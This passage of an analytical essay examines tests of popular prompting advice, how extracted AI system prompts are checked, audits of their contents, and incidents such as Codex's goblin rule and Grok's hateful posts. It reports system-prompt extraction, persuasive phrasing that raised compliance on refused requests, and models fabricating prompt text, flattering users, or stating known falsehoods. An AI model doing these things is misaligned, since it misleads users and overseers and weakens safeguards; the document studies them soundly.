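Piper's long prompt did slightly worse on most measures, but the test is too small to show that it does harm. The share of photos o3 placed within 100 km was 5 percentage points lower with the prompt. A rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% range from about 15 points worse to 5 points better. A modest benefit is still possible, but the dramatic one people believed in is very unlikely.

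There are two other reasons for caution. The photos were public, so OpenAI may have trained o3 on some of them, but Goedecke thinks the models would have done better if they had memorized the answers. Piper also tells o3 in the prompt to wait for the user's approval before it searches the web, so a test that scores only the first reply would leave out the search stage.

Goedecke attributes the prompt's reputation to o3 already being good at the task. People who pasted in the thousand-word prompt and got an impressive answer gave the prompt some of the credit. Asking o3 how to improve the prompt strengthened this impression, because models readily invent accounts of their own reasoning and agree that a change helped. The comparison cost about $15 and took about six hours of distracted work.

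A few words can still affect whether a model attempts a task. When one user gave o3 five photos with the words "This picture was taken", it guessed locations for three, but with "Here is a picture" it guessed none. The first phrase seems to have made the user's request clearer without making o3 better at geography.

### Controlled tests of popular advice

People share other prompts as ways to get better answers to almost any question. The best-known tests of this advice come from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, neither of which was a reasoning model. They asked each question 100 times per model with each version of the prompt. One version began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you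 to answer the following question."

A model could pass a question under three standards, by answering correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Under the 51-run standard, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions when the prompt included "please". GPT-4o passed 4 points more when the prompt was phrased as an order, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. Neither model showed a clear difference under the stricter standards.

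The researchers made 18 pairwise comparisons of the polite, commanding and plain versions across the two models and three standards, and only the 6.6-point gap was statistically significant. If the wording made no difference, 18 independent comparisons would still have about a 10% chance of producing at least one result that extreme.

Wording mattered much more on some individual questions. On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between "please" and the order. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the extremes out of 198 questions, but the gaps are much too large to be luck over 100 runs. Somebody who tried both wordings on one of these questions would be right that the wording had a huge effect on that question, but wrong to recommend it for others, because the effects nearly cancel out across the full set.

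The standard prompt's instruction on how to format the answer made more difference. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1 under the 100-run standard, but made no clear difference under the 51-run standard. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more problems.

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarizes the lab's later reports on other popular tricks. Offering a model a tip or threatening it didn't significantly improve its performance on difficult benchmarks. Performance on some individual questions again changed dramatically, but nobody could predict which ones. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert didn't reliably make it more accurate, and telling it that it was an expert in the wrong field sometimes made it less accurate. Asking it to answer as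 a layperson or a toddler often reduced accuracy.

Expert personas may still help with other tasks. Kiledjian (2026) describes a study from the University of Southern California that tested them on six models. Scores for drafting professional emails rose from 7 to 9 out of 10, while accuracy on factual questions fell. A marketing writer and a chemistry student could therefore both be right in giving opposite reviews of the same prompt.

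Research on tone is similarly mixed. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts scored higher on multiple-choice questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes the reverse from personal experience with AI, where impolite prompts seemed to get less useful replies and the frustrated user then became ruder. These observations could both be true, since one concerns multiple-choice accuracy and the other concerns the quality of a long conversation.

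Wording can have a much larger effect on whether a model complies with a request. In another Wharton study, persuasive phrasing raised GPT-4o mini's compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0% on requests it was designed to refuse. The model already had whatever knowledge it used in those replies.

Asking a model to work step by step is the one popular trick that once had very strong evidence behind it, but changes in model training have made it less useful. According to the Wharton summary, these requests modestly improved non-reasoning models' average performance but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models, which already work through a problem before replying, gained very little and took 20–80% longer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which the benefit was large for tasks such as symbolic manipulation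 and often negligible for questions about facts or common sense.

Newer tests show a similar pattern. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compares several kinds of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt and reports that lighter guidance starts to work better as models improve. The researchers note that developers now train models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so the models write out steps without being asked. Detailed instructions about how to reason may then interfere. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how well a strategy works on these models also depends on temperature, a randomness setting that people who copy a prompt into a chat app usually can't see.

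The AI Dungeon players' discovery became a standard prompt and then a training method, which made the prompt far less useful. The "think step by step" found in old collections was excellent advice for the models of 2022.

### Testing before release

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks before the public could use it, but its published results understated what the model could do. Gwern collected several examples. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper and above 70% with better prompts. For translation from French to English, OpenAI's prompt with ten examples did worse than one with only the labels "French" and "English". GPT-3 had apparently treated the ten examples as a story to continue. Its arithmetic improved when people put commas in large numbers, because of how it split numbers into fragments.

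Gwern (2020) wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 1%, since a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing every time. But the 300 failures are weak evidence of how the model would do with a different prompt, or with the same prompt and a calculator. The reliability of a developer's finding that a model can't do something therefore depends on the range of prompts, settings and tools the developer tried.

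Someone who believes a model has a capability can always blame failed attempts on the prompt, so those failures alone can't refute the claim. The model's output probabilities can provide better evidence of absence. When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, a task with only two possible answers, the probabilities the model gave to 0 and 1 stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. If the model had been starting to learn the task from the examples, it should have leaned toward the right answer. Outsiders can run this check only when the developer lets them see the probabilities.

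Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it on examples of the task. Gwern expected this to work at least as well as a good prompt and to take less human effort than fixing the prompts for each of dozens of benchmarks. If a model still fails after serious fine-tuning, it probably lacks the ability. Success is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the model something new.

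The tests of popular advice suggest that trying every tip, threat and compliment is a poor use of evaluators' time. Worked examples, written-out steps and a clear answer format have a better record, because they change how the model does the task. Developers also have information that forum users lack. If Kang is right that OpenAI trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style problems, its staff could have predicted the photo results from a list of the training tasks.

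Evaluators would have to repeat the work for every model. In Goedecke's test, the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were both clearly worse than o3 at locating photos. A capability that users discovered in one model may be weaker in its successor, and an old model's failure on a test is weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

Public testing can't fill all the gaps, because users most easily find the abilities they can check. Anyone can tell whether o3 has correctly identified where their own holiday photo was taken. If a model could date a medieval manuscript from the handwriting, only someone who already knew the date, or could work it out, would recognize a correct answer. That person would also have to think of asking, and keep trying if the first prompt failed. An ability like this could go unnoticed for the whole time a model is available.

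## Whether extracted system prompts are accurate, and what they contain

Anyone with access to the same model can check a shared user prompt by running it, but an extracted system prompt is harder to check because other people can't see the original. Suppose a hotel-booking chatbot keeps recommending expensive rooms, and somebody posts what they say are its instructions, including a line about promoting suites. Readers need to know whether the company wrote that line before using it to explain the recommendations.

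### How a copy can be wrong

The model may have invented some or all of an extracted system prompt. Models are good at writing plausible instructions, so an invented line would look just like a real one. Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025) quotes a passage saying that Richard Weiss, who recovered a document about Claude's character in late 2025, was used to Claude models making up sections at the start of their system prompts. The text after an invented section may be genuine, so a reader has to judge each passage separately.

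Other copies are incomplete. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 AI products, used a copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt with 102,000 characters. Another collection's copy had 237,000 because it included the full technical descriptions of the model's tools. Both copies may be accurate in what they include, but the shorter one lacks more than half the text of the longer one.

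A copy can also combine text from different versions of a prompt. If someone recovers the first half on Monday from a free account, and the second half on Thursday from a paid account with web search switched on, every sentence may be real even though the product never ran on the combined text. Lin and colleagues found an overlap of only 26.1% between two copies of GPT-5's prompt, which they attributed to different extraction dates and tool configurations.

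Even a perfect copy of a system prompt can go out of date within days. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, keeps a public history of some of its prompts on GitHub. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces changes the company made to one of them on July 9, 12 and 15, 2025. A copy made on July 8 would have been out of date the next day, and a reader who found it undated in a collection would have no way of knowing.

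### Comparing copies

The people who maintain the collections told Lin and colleagues that they check a prompt by extracting it several times in separate chats and making sure that the results agree and suit the product. If a model were making up a 1,000-word passage, and at each word had a 1% chance of choosing a different one from last time, its chance of writing the same passage twice would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Identical results are therefore good evidence that the model is reproducing existing text.

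However, this check works only if the model's settings leave some randomness. With randomness turned off, a model will give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is true. The model may also be reproducing something from its training data, such as an older prompt that people posted online.

Agreement between copies is better evidence if different people extracted them separately. Of the 88 prompts that Lin and colleagues audited, 50 had a copy of the same product's prompt in another collection, and 38 did not. Only 22 of the 50 overlapped by more than 70%, and eight were nearly identical. They conclude that the overlap shows that their dataset is reliable, which is too generous when three-quarters of the 88 prompts had no close match. The low scores don't show that the prompts are fake either, since incomplete and outdated copies also produce them.

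Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, had even less to compare. They merged four GitHub collections in June and July 2026 to get 407 prompts from 62 companies. Of these files, 341 had no near-duplicate in another collection. Where copies agree, one maintainer may have taken the text from another. The two studies also share three source collections, so similar findings from both are weaker confirmation than they seem.

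### Code, company statements and published prompts

When a product is open source, like the coding assistant Cline, people can compare an extracted prompt with the one in the released code. They need to use the same release the prompt was extracted from and know how the program builds its prompt, because software often assembles the text from pieces according to the user's settings.

Sometimes people find the instructions outside the model, which removes the risk that the model invented them. On October 8, 2026, the privacy software company Redact found instructions for a chatbot in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages, where they didn't show on screen. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and saved a copy of each. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102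 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that 80 of those pages contained the instructions.

Redact sells privacy tools and so had an interest in the story, but WIRED journalists found the same text in archived copies of the pages from October 9, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug. They were gone by October 18. This is about the strongest evidence available, although Rijo still lists how long the instructions had been on the pages as an open question.

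Companies never confirm most extracted prompts. Without confirmation, an extracted prompt can only be checked against a published one, which exists for only a few products. In the four collections that Patsakis and colleagues merged, the only dated archive of prompts from the developer itself was Anthropic's, which accounts for 31 of the 407 files.

### Measuring the overlap

Patsakis and colleagues compare texts using word 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive words. Call the set of 5-grams in the published prompt A and the set in the extracted prompt B. Two measures are useful:

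- Containment is |A∩B|/|A|, the share of the published prompt's 5-grams that also appear in the extracted one.
- Jaccard similarity is |A∩B|/|A∪B|, the number of 5-grams the texts share divided by the number of different 5-grams in the two together.

Suppose a museum chatbot's published prompt is "Answer in two short paragraphs and be polite." It has eight words and therefore four 5-grams:

1. answer in two short paragraphs
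2. in two short paragraphs and
3. two short paragraphs and be
4. short paragraphs and be polite

The extracted version is "Answer in two short paragraphs and be friendly. Use the calendar tool to check opening hours." It has 16 words and 12 5-grams. The first three 5-grams above appear in both texts, but the fourth doesn't because the extracted version has "friendly" instead of "polite", so containment is 3/4, or 75%. The two texts have 4 + 12 − 3 = 13 different 5-grams between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/13, or about 23%.

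The sentence about the calendar tool doesn't affect containment. Adding 10,000 invented words after it would still leave containment at 75%, because neither A nor the number of shared 5-grams would change. Somebody could score 100% by copying a published prompt and adding anything to it. Containment therefore measures only how much of the official text appears in the extracted version.

Jaccard similarity does fall when one text has extra material, which makes it better for finding duplicates. Patsakis and colleagues treated two files from the same company as copies of one document if their similarity was at least 0.85. They had to add a rule about file names, because Anthropic's prompts for an Opus and a Sonnet model from the same day can have a similarity of 0.97. If a collector filed one of those prompts under the other model's name, a similarity score would hardly reveal the mistake.

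Both measures are sensitive to small edits. Changing one word can alter as many as five 5-grams, so a low score may come from a missing section or from light rewording throughout.

### Five Claude prompts in two versions

Patsakis and colleagues found five Claude models for which they had both a published and an extracted prompt.

| Claude model | Published prompt (words) | Extracted prompt (words) | Times longer | Containment |
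|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 | 76% |

For four of the models, the extracted file contains most of the published text word for word. Mean containment is 76%, or 86% without Sonnet 4.6, which is at 38%. Patsakis and colleagues flag the Sonnet result but don't explain it. Anthropic may have revised the prompt between the two copies, or the model may have reworded it when reproducing it. Changing about one word in eight, spread evenly, would be enough to lower containment to that level.

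These results make it very unlikely that the extracted prompts were entirely made up. They are much weaker evidence that the other roughly 17,000 words in each file are accurate, because there is no official version to compare them with. That text is mostly about tools, and a reader who wants to rely on it needs a second copy or a statement from Anthropic to confirm it.

The extra text also changes the apparent focus of the prompts. On average, safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published versions and 8.9% of the extracted ones, while tools and procedures make up 17.1% and 57.2%. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,060 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in an extracted one. Safety is a smaller share of the extracted prompt because that prompt also has about 11,600 words on tools and procedures. The smaller share therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic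 publishes the safety rules and hides a laxer prompt.

Patsakis and colleagues also measured how much the prompts changed from one version to the next, counting words added plus words removed. In Anthropic's published prompts, the average change was 1,319 words for Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus models. In a series of extracted Claude prompts covering a similar period, it was 15,049 words, more than ten times as much. They warn that a series of extracted prompts shows instability in the collection and can't be treated as the product's history.

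Some of the tenfold gap comes from length. If the extracted prompts in this series were also about 6.6 times as long as the published ones, editing both at the same rate would change about 6.6 times as many words in the extracted prompts. The rest of the gap could come from collectors capturing different parts of the prompt each time, or from Anthropic changing its tool instructions more often than its published text. We can't tell which from the published prompts, because they omit most of the tool instructions.

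### What fills the prompts

Patsakis and colleagues split all 407 files into paragraph-sized blocks and had a program assign each block to the category whose keywords it matched best. Tools and procedures took up 58.0% of the words, followed by formatting and style (12.4%), memory and context (7.4%), and safety policy (5.4%). The model's identity or persona took up only 2.9%. In prompts for coding assistants and autonomous agents, tools and procedures took up over 80%.

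The most forceful language follows the same pattern. Among 4,725 lines with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about using tools and 478 were about editing files and code safely, but only 56 were about harmful content. Extracted prompts mostly contain instructions such as when to run a search and how to format the answer, rather than a company's secret values.

The classification is rough. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found that the program had classified 35 (73%) correctly, including four of the six tool blocks and four of the six safety blocks. They scored the check automatically, without independent human coders. A block that mentions both tools and safety counts only toward the category it matches better, so a safety condition inside a long tool description is left out of the safety total.

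Errors on that scale probably don't reverse the result. If a third of the words labeled as tool text were really about safety, and a third of those labeled as safety text were about something else, tool text would still lead safety text by about 39% to 23%. But the sample has only six blocks per category, so the program's true precision for tool text could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Results from an off-the-shelf readability program, which doesn't use the same categories, offer some support. Longer prompts had a smaller share of difficult words, as they would if most of the added length were plain, repetitive tool instructions.

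The totals also reflect whose prompts people collect. Prompts from Anthropic and OpenAI make up 210 of the 407 files, and the longest prompts count the most because the percentages are shares of words. Prompts that nobody managed to extract are missing. A sentence about what to do when a user mentions suicide can matter more than ten pages on spreadsheets, so the share of words is a poor measure of importance, as Patsakis and colleagues themselves point out.

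Long prompts are hard to keep consistent. The researchers found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 files. These don't necessarily conflict, since a company may want short chat replies and long reports, but someone has to check whether they do. The prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent is 34,900 words long and contains 922 details that can become outdated, such as dates, links and model names. Many are repeats; for instance, its 753 mentions of model names refer to only 15 models.

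Prompts from different companies also share text. RooCode began as a copy of Cline's public code, and 54% of its prompt's 5-grams appear in Cline's. For Tencent's CodeBuddy the figure is 50%, and its opening description of itself is identical to Cline's except for the name. Other prompts are similar in meaning but share little wording, possibly because companies building similar products need similar instructions. For example, the prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp score 0.915 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.014. None of these scores shows who copied from whom.

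### Instructions that work against users

Word counts can't show whether instructions are good or bad for the people who use a product, which is what Lin and colleagues wanted to know. They judged individual passages on eight dimensions:

- being open about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for users' choices, without manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
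- fairness and neutrality

A passage could be protective or problematic on each. For example, "NEVER lie or make things up" is protective on truthfulness, while an instruction to deny being an AI is problematic on openness. The researchers skipped instructions that a product needs to work at all, so they left out much of the tool text that dominates the other study's word counts.

In the first of three review rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 went through each prompt and proposed passages and labels, erring on the side of including too many. Six trained annotators then screened the proposals and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed what was left and kept a problematic label only if all three agreed. Before starting, the annotators had labeled the same 20 passages and reached an agreement score of 0.933, which is high but based on very few examples.

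The paper's abstract mentions 3,249 instructions, while its results section has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. A passage has several labels if it bears on several dimensions. The results section's count is the one to use because it is broken down into 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones.

Almost every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 of the 88 had one for each of the eight dimensions. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one instruction against users' interests. These products averaged about two problematic labels each, for a total of 74.

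The most common problem concerned users' choices and affected 18.2% of products. Many of these cases involved coding assistants and other agents instructed to carry out planned actions without asking first. Whether that works against users is debatable. Someone who asks an agent to rename 300 photos probably doesn't want to approve each one, but they would want it to ask before deleting any. If the researchers had accepted all of those instructions, and the 16 products with this problem had no others, the number of products with problems would have fallen from 34 to 18, or about 20% of those studied.

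The labels could also be too lenient. Lin and colleagues set aside 29 passages from 15 products as a gray area, including instructions to imitate a human as closely as possible, encourage emotional attachment, let users override the default behavior and relax content rules. If all of these passages counted as problematic, the share of products with a problem would be between 38.6% and 55.7%, depending on how many of the 15 were already among the 34.

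Some gray-area passages closely resemble ones labeled problematic. The researchers put "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" in the gray area, but they labeled as problematic a passage that has the model steer the conversation somewhere new and never close it with an answer. They also put one instruction lifting restrictions on adult sexual content in the gray area and labeled another, about violent adult fiction, as problematic. Requiring all three experts to agree protects companies from unfair accusations, but it also lets one hesitant expert keep an instruction out of the problematic category. The 38.6% is better read as the share of products with an instruction that all three experts were willing to call problematic.

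Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic came out best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels per product and 0.1 problematic ones. However, Anthropic's own model proposed the passages that people then checked, and repeating the first step with another company's model would show whether this affected the result. Anthropic's prompts are also long, and longer prompts have room for more instructions of every kind. Patsakis and colleagues found about 26 times as many mentions of harm in Anthropic's files as in xAI's, but the rates per 10,000 words were nearly equal, at 69.0 and 65.7.

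Prompt length also complicates the trend over time. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective labels per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, which Lin and colleagues see as a sign that developers are paying more attention to users. But the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. Some of the growth in length may come from collectors getting better at recovering whole prompts.

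### The document about Claude's character

The best-documented recovery of a hidden text is of a document about Claude's values, not a system prompt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Weiss was looking at the model's system prompt and noticed a section called "soul_overview" that seemed too specific to be invented. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical. The full text he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long and described Anthropic's mission and the values the company wanted Claude to have.

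Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the document to train the model. A model can reproduce passages that appeared often enough in its training data, which would explain the ten near-identical responses. But the responses weren't enough to establish that Anthropic had written the document or how it had used it, so Willison held off writing about the discovery.

On December 2, 2025, Willison reported that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document, including through supervised learning (training on examples of good responses). Askell said the company was still revising the document. She described most of the recovered versions as "pretty faithful to the underlying document" but not always completely accurate, so her confirmation does not establish that any particular sentence is accurate.

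Anthropic published the full document in January 2026, calling it a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave and explains that Claude uses the text to create training data, such as example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the recovered text.

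Anthropic kept working on the constitution before publishing it, so differences between the published version and Weiss's copy aren't necessarily errors in the copy. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, compared the two in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Weiss's copy included a sentence about Claude's helpfulness being critical to the revenue that Anthropic needs for its mission, and Barak was glad to see that Anthropic had removed it. Anthropic probably did remove the sentence, given Askell's general endorsement of the copy, but comparing it with the constitution can't rule out an error in the copy. That would require the version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

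## What an instruction in a system prompt says about the model

Suppose the hotel company confirms that its chatbot's instructions include a line about promoting suites. That line may be why the chatbot recommends expensive rooms. But the company might also have added it because the model kept recommending the cheapest room and would do so again without the line. We can't tell which is true from the instructions alone, even if the text is accurate.

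In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually hint that somebody once did what the sign warns against. By this analogy, a system prompt is often a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to.

The rule fits much of the Claude 4 prompt. Anthropic tells Claude not to use lists in casual chat, and not to explain its refusals because the explanations sound "preachy and annoying". In the extracted instructions for the search tool, it also tells Claude not to thank the user for search results, very likely because someone had seen Claude do so.

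Other lines in the prompt don't fit. Anthropic includes the current date because the model has no other way of knowing it. The ban on helping with chemical weapons doesn't imply that an earlier Claude gave such help. An instruction can have at least four explanations:

- It corrects a habit that the developer has seen in the model.
- It causes a behavior that the model would not otherwise show, whether or not the developer intended this.
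- It guards against something that the developer has never seen the model do.
- It meets a legal or product need, such as avoiding a lawsuit or sending billing questions to the right page.

The wording often doesn't show which explanation is right. Near the end of the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude never to begin by praising the user's question. Claude may have had that habit, or Anthropic may have been trying to prevent a problem seen in a competitor's model, since OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier.

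### The goblins in Codex

The best-documented correction is in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI publishes on GitHub with the code for the command-line version. In late April 2026, readers noticed an instruction for the new GPT-5.5 model that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". It also covers all other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the line appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

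Readers had several theories about the line. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* raised the possibility that the words were a tripwire for detecting attacks, but suggested that a tripwire would use more random words. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched the chat logs of some agents running on GPT-5.5 and found that one had used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, told Roth that this was "one of the reasons" for the line and denied that it was a marketing gimmick.

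By then, outsiders had good evidence that OpenAI was correcting a habit, but they could not find out where it came from. OpenAI explained the habit's origin in a blog post on April 29. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* attributes the post to the public attention.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was too familiar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so goblins may still have been rare. The company was not especially worried at the time.

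Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked for a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. The parts it has released don't mention goblins, and the prompt couldn't explain why a third of goblin mentions came from users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin".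 In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with either word.

Suppose the model writes ten answers about why a program crashed, and two of them blame a goblin. If those two score highest for playfulness, the model will blame goblins more often in the next round. The company then uses good answers from these rounds as examples for further training. These examples no longer depend on the Nerdy prompt, so the model learns to mention goblins as a normal part of explaining a crash. It then writes more answers that mention goblins, and some of those become training examples too.

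Two findings support this explanation. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI gave the reward only with it. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These are the six creatures named in the Codex instruction. Frogs are missing from the instruction, and OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in the data were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't report a direct test, which would compare two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and outsiders can't check its figures.

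OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added the instruction. OpenAI had been looking into the problem for about five months before the line became news. The public find led to a public explanation of a problem that staff and users had already noticed.

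In its assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the models handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones and had room for improvement on child safety. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its Claude app. The published prompts are consistent with that. Anthropic's prompt page for Fable 5, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has rules on both subjects that are missing from *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), which is only 12 days older. One of the new rules tells Claude not to suggest a mental health diagnosis that the user hasn't mentioned.

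### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement quoted by IT-Online. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

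xAI didn't release the wording. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide narrative as real and to include it even in answers to unrelated questions. That fits xAI's description, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter. The case for the prompt as the cause rests mainly on xAI's admission and on the behavior itself. A single instruction placed before every conversation would explain why the same odd subject suddenly came up everywhere.

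After this incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, so outsiders could examine them in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, the company added an instruction to the published prompts that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself MechaHitler.

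In the notes collected under *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison's best guess on July 10 was that the cause was the new line and another published one, which told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports its account of a code update on the night of July 7, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours. xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, tests that remove an instruction and rerun the same inputs. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified:

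- One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to reply just like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the post.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to match whatever came earlier in the thread, including hate speech. The line about offending people looks risky, but a reader could easily pass over the one about matching a post's tone. It would probably be harmless in a thread about gardening. Whether an instruction causes trouble can depend on what users have written, and a reader of the prompt can't see that.

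Willison also pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone relying on that record would have been studying the wrong text.

The model matters as well. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into such posts, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety if one was enough for Grok. His comparison was informal, but models do differ in how far they follow bad instructions. Anthropic reports that, in some situations, Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than the company's other recent models to follow system prompts that ask it to state things it knows are false. xAI also had a reason to blame old instructions, which are easier to remove than a fault in the model, and it gave no results from its ablations.

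On July 15, xAI described two more problems, this time with the newer Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion. xAI added instructions telling Grok to form its views through independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. These instructions correct specific problems, but a reader who didn't know the history might take them for general advice about thinking for oneself.

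### Legal, product and precautionary lines

Some instructions supply facts missing from the model's training data and have little to do with its habits. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic explains that it suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended.

Legal motives are harder to establish, because companies seldom admit to them. The September 1 prompt published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, poems and book passages or drawing well-known characters. News had broken within the previous few days that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubted that the timing was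 a coincidence.

The timing suggests that the new section may be a response to the lawsuit, but Anthropic's concern about copyright is older. In May 2025, the extracted search instructions for Claude 4 already prohibited Claude from quoting lyrics in any form or admitting to copyright infringement. The new section is also missing from the Opus 5 prompt of November 9, 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). A company worried about a lawsuit would presumably want the same rule for both models, though Opus 5 may get it in a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison suggests that the rules on drawing were added simply because Fable had become good enough at making pictures with code for copying to be an issue.

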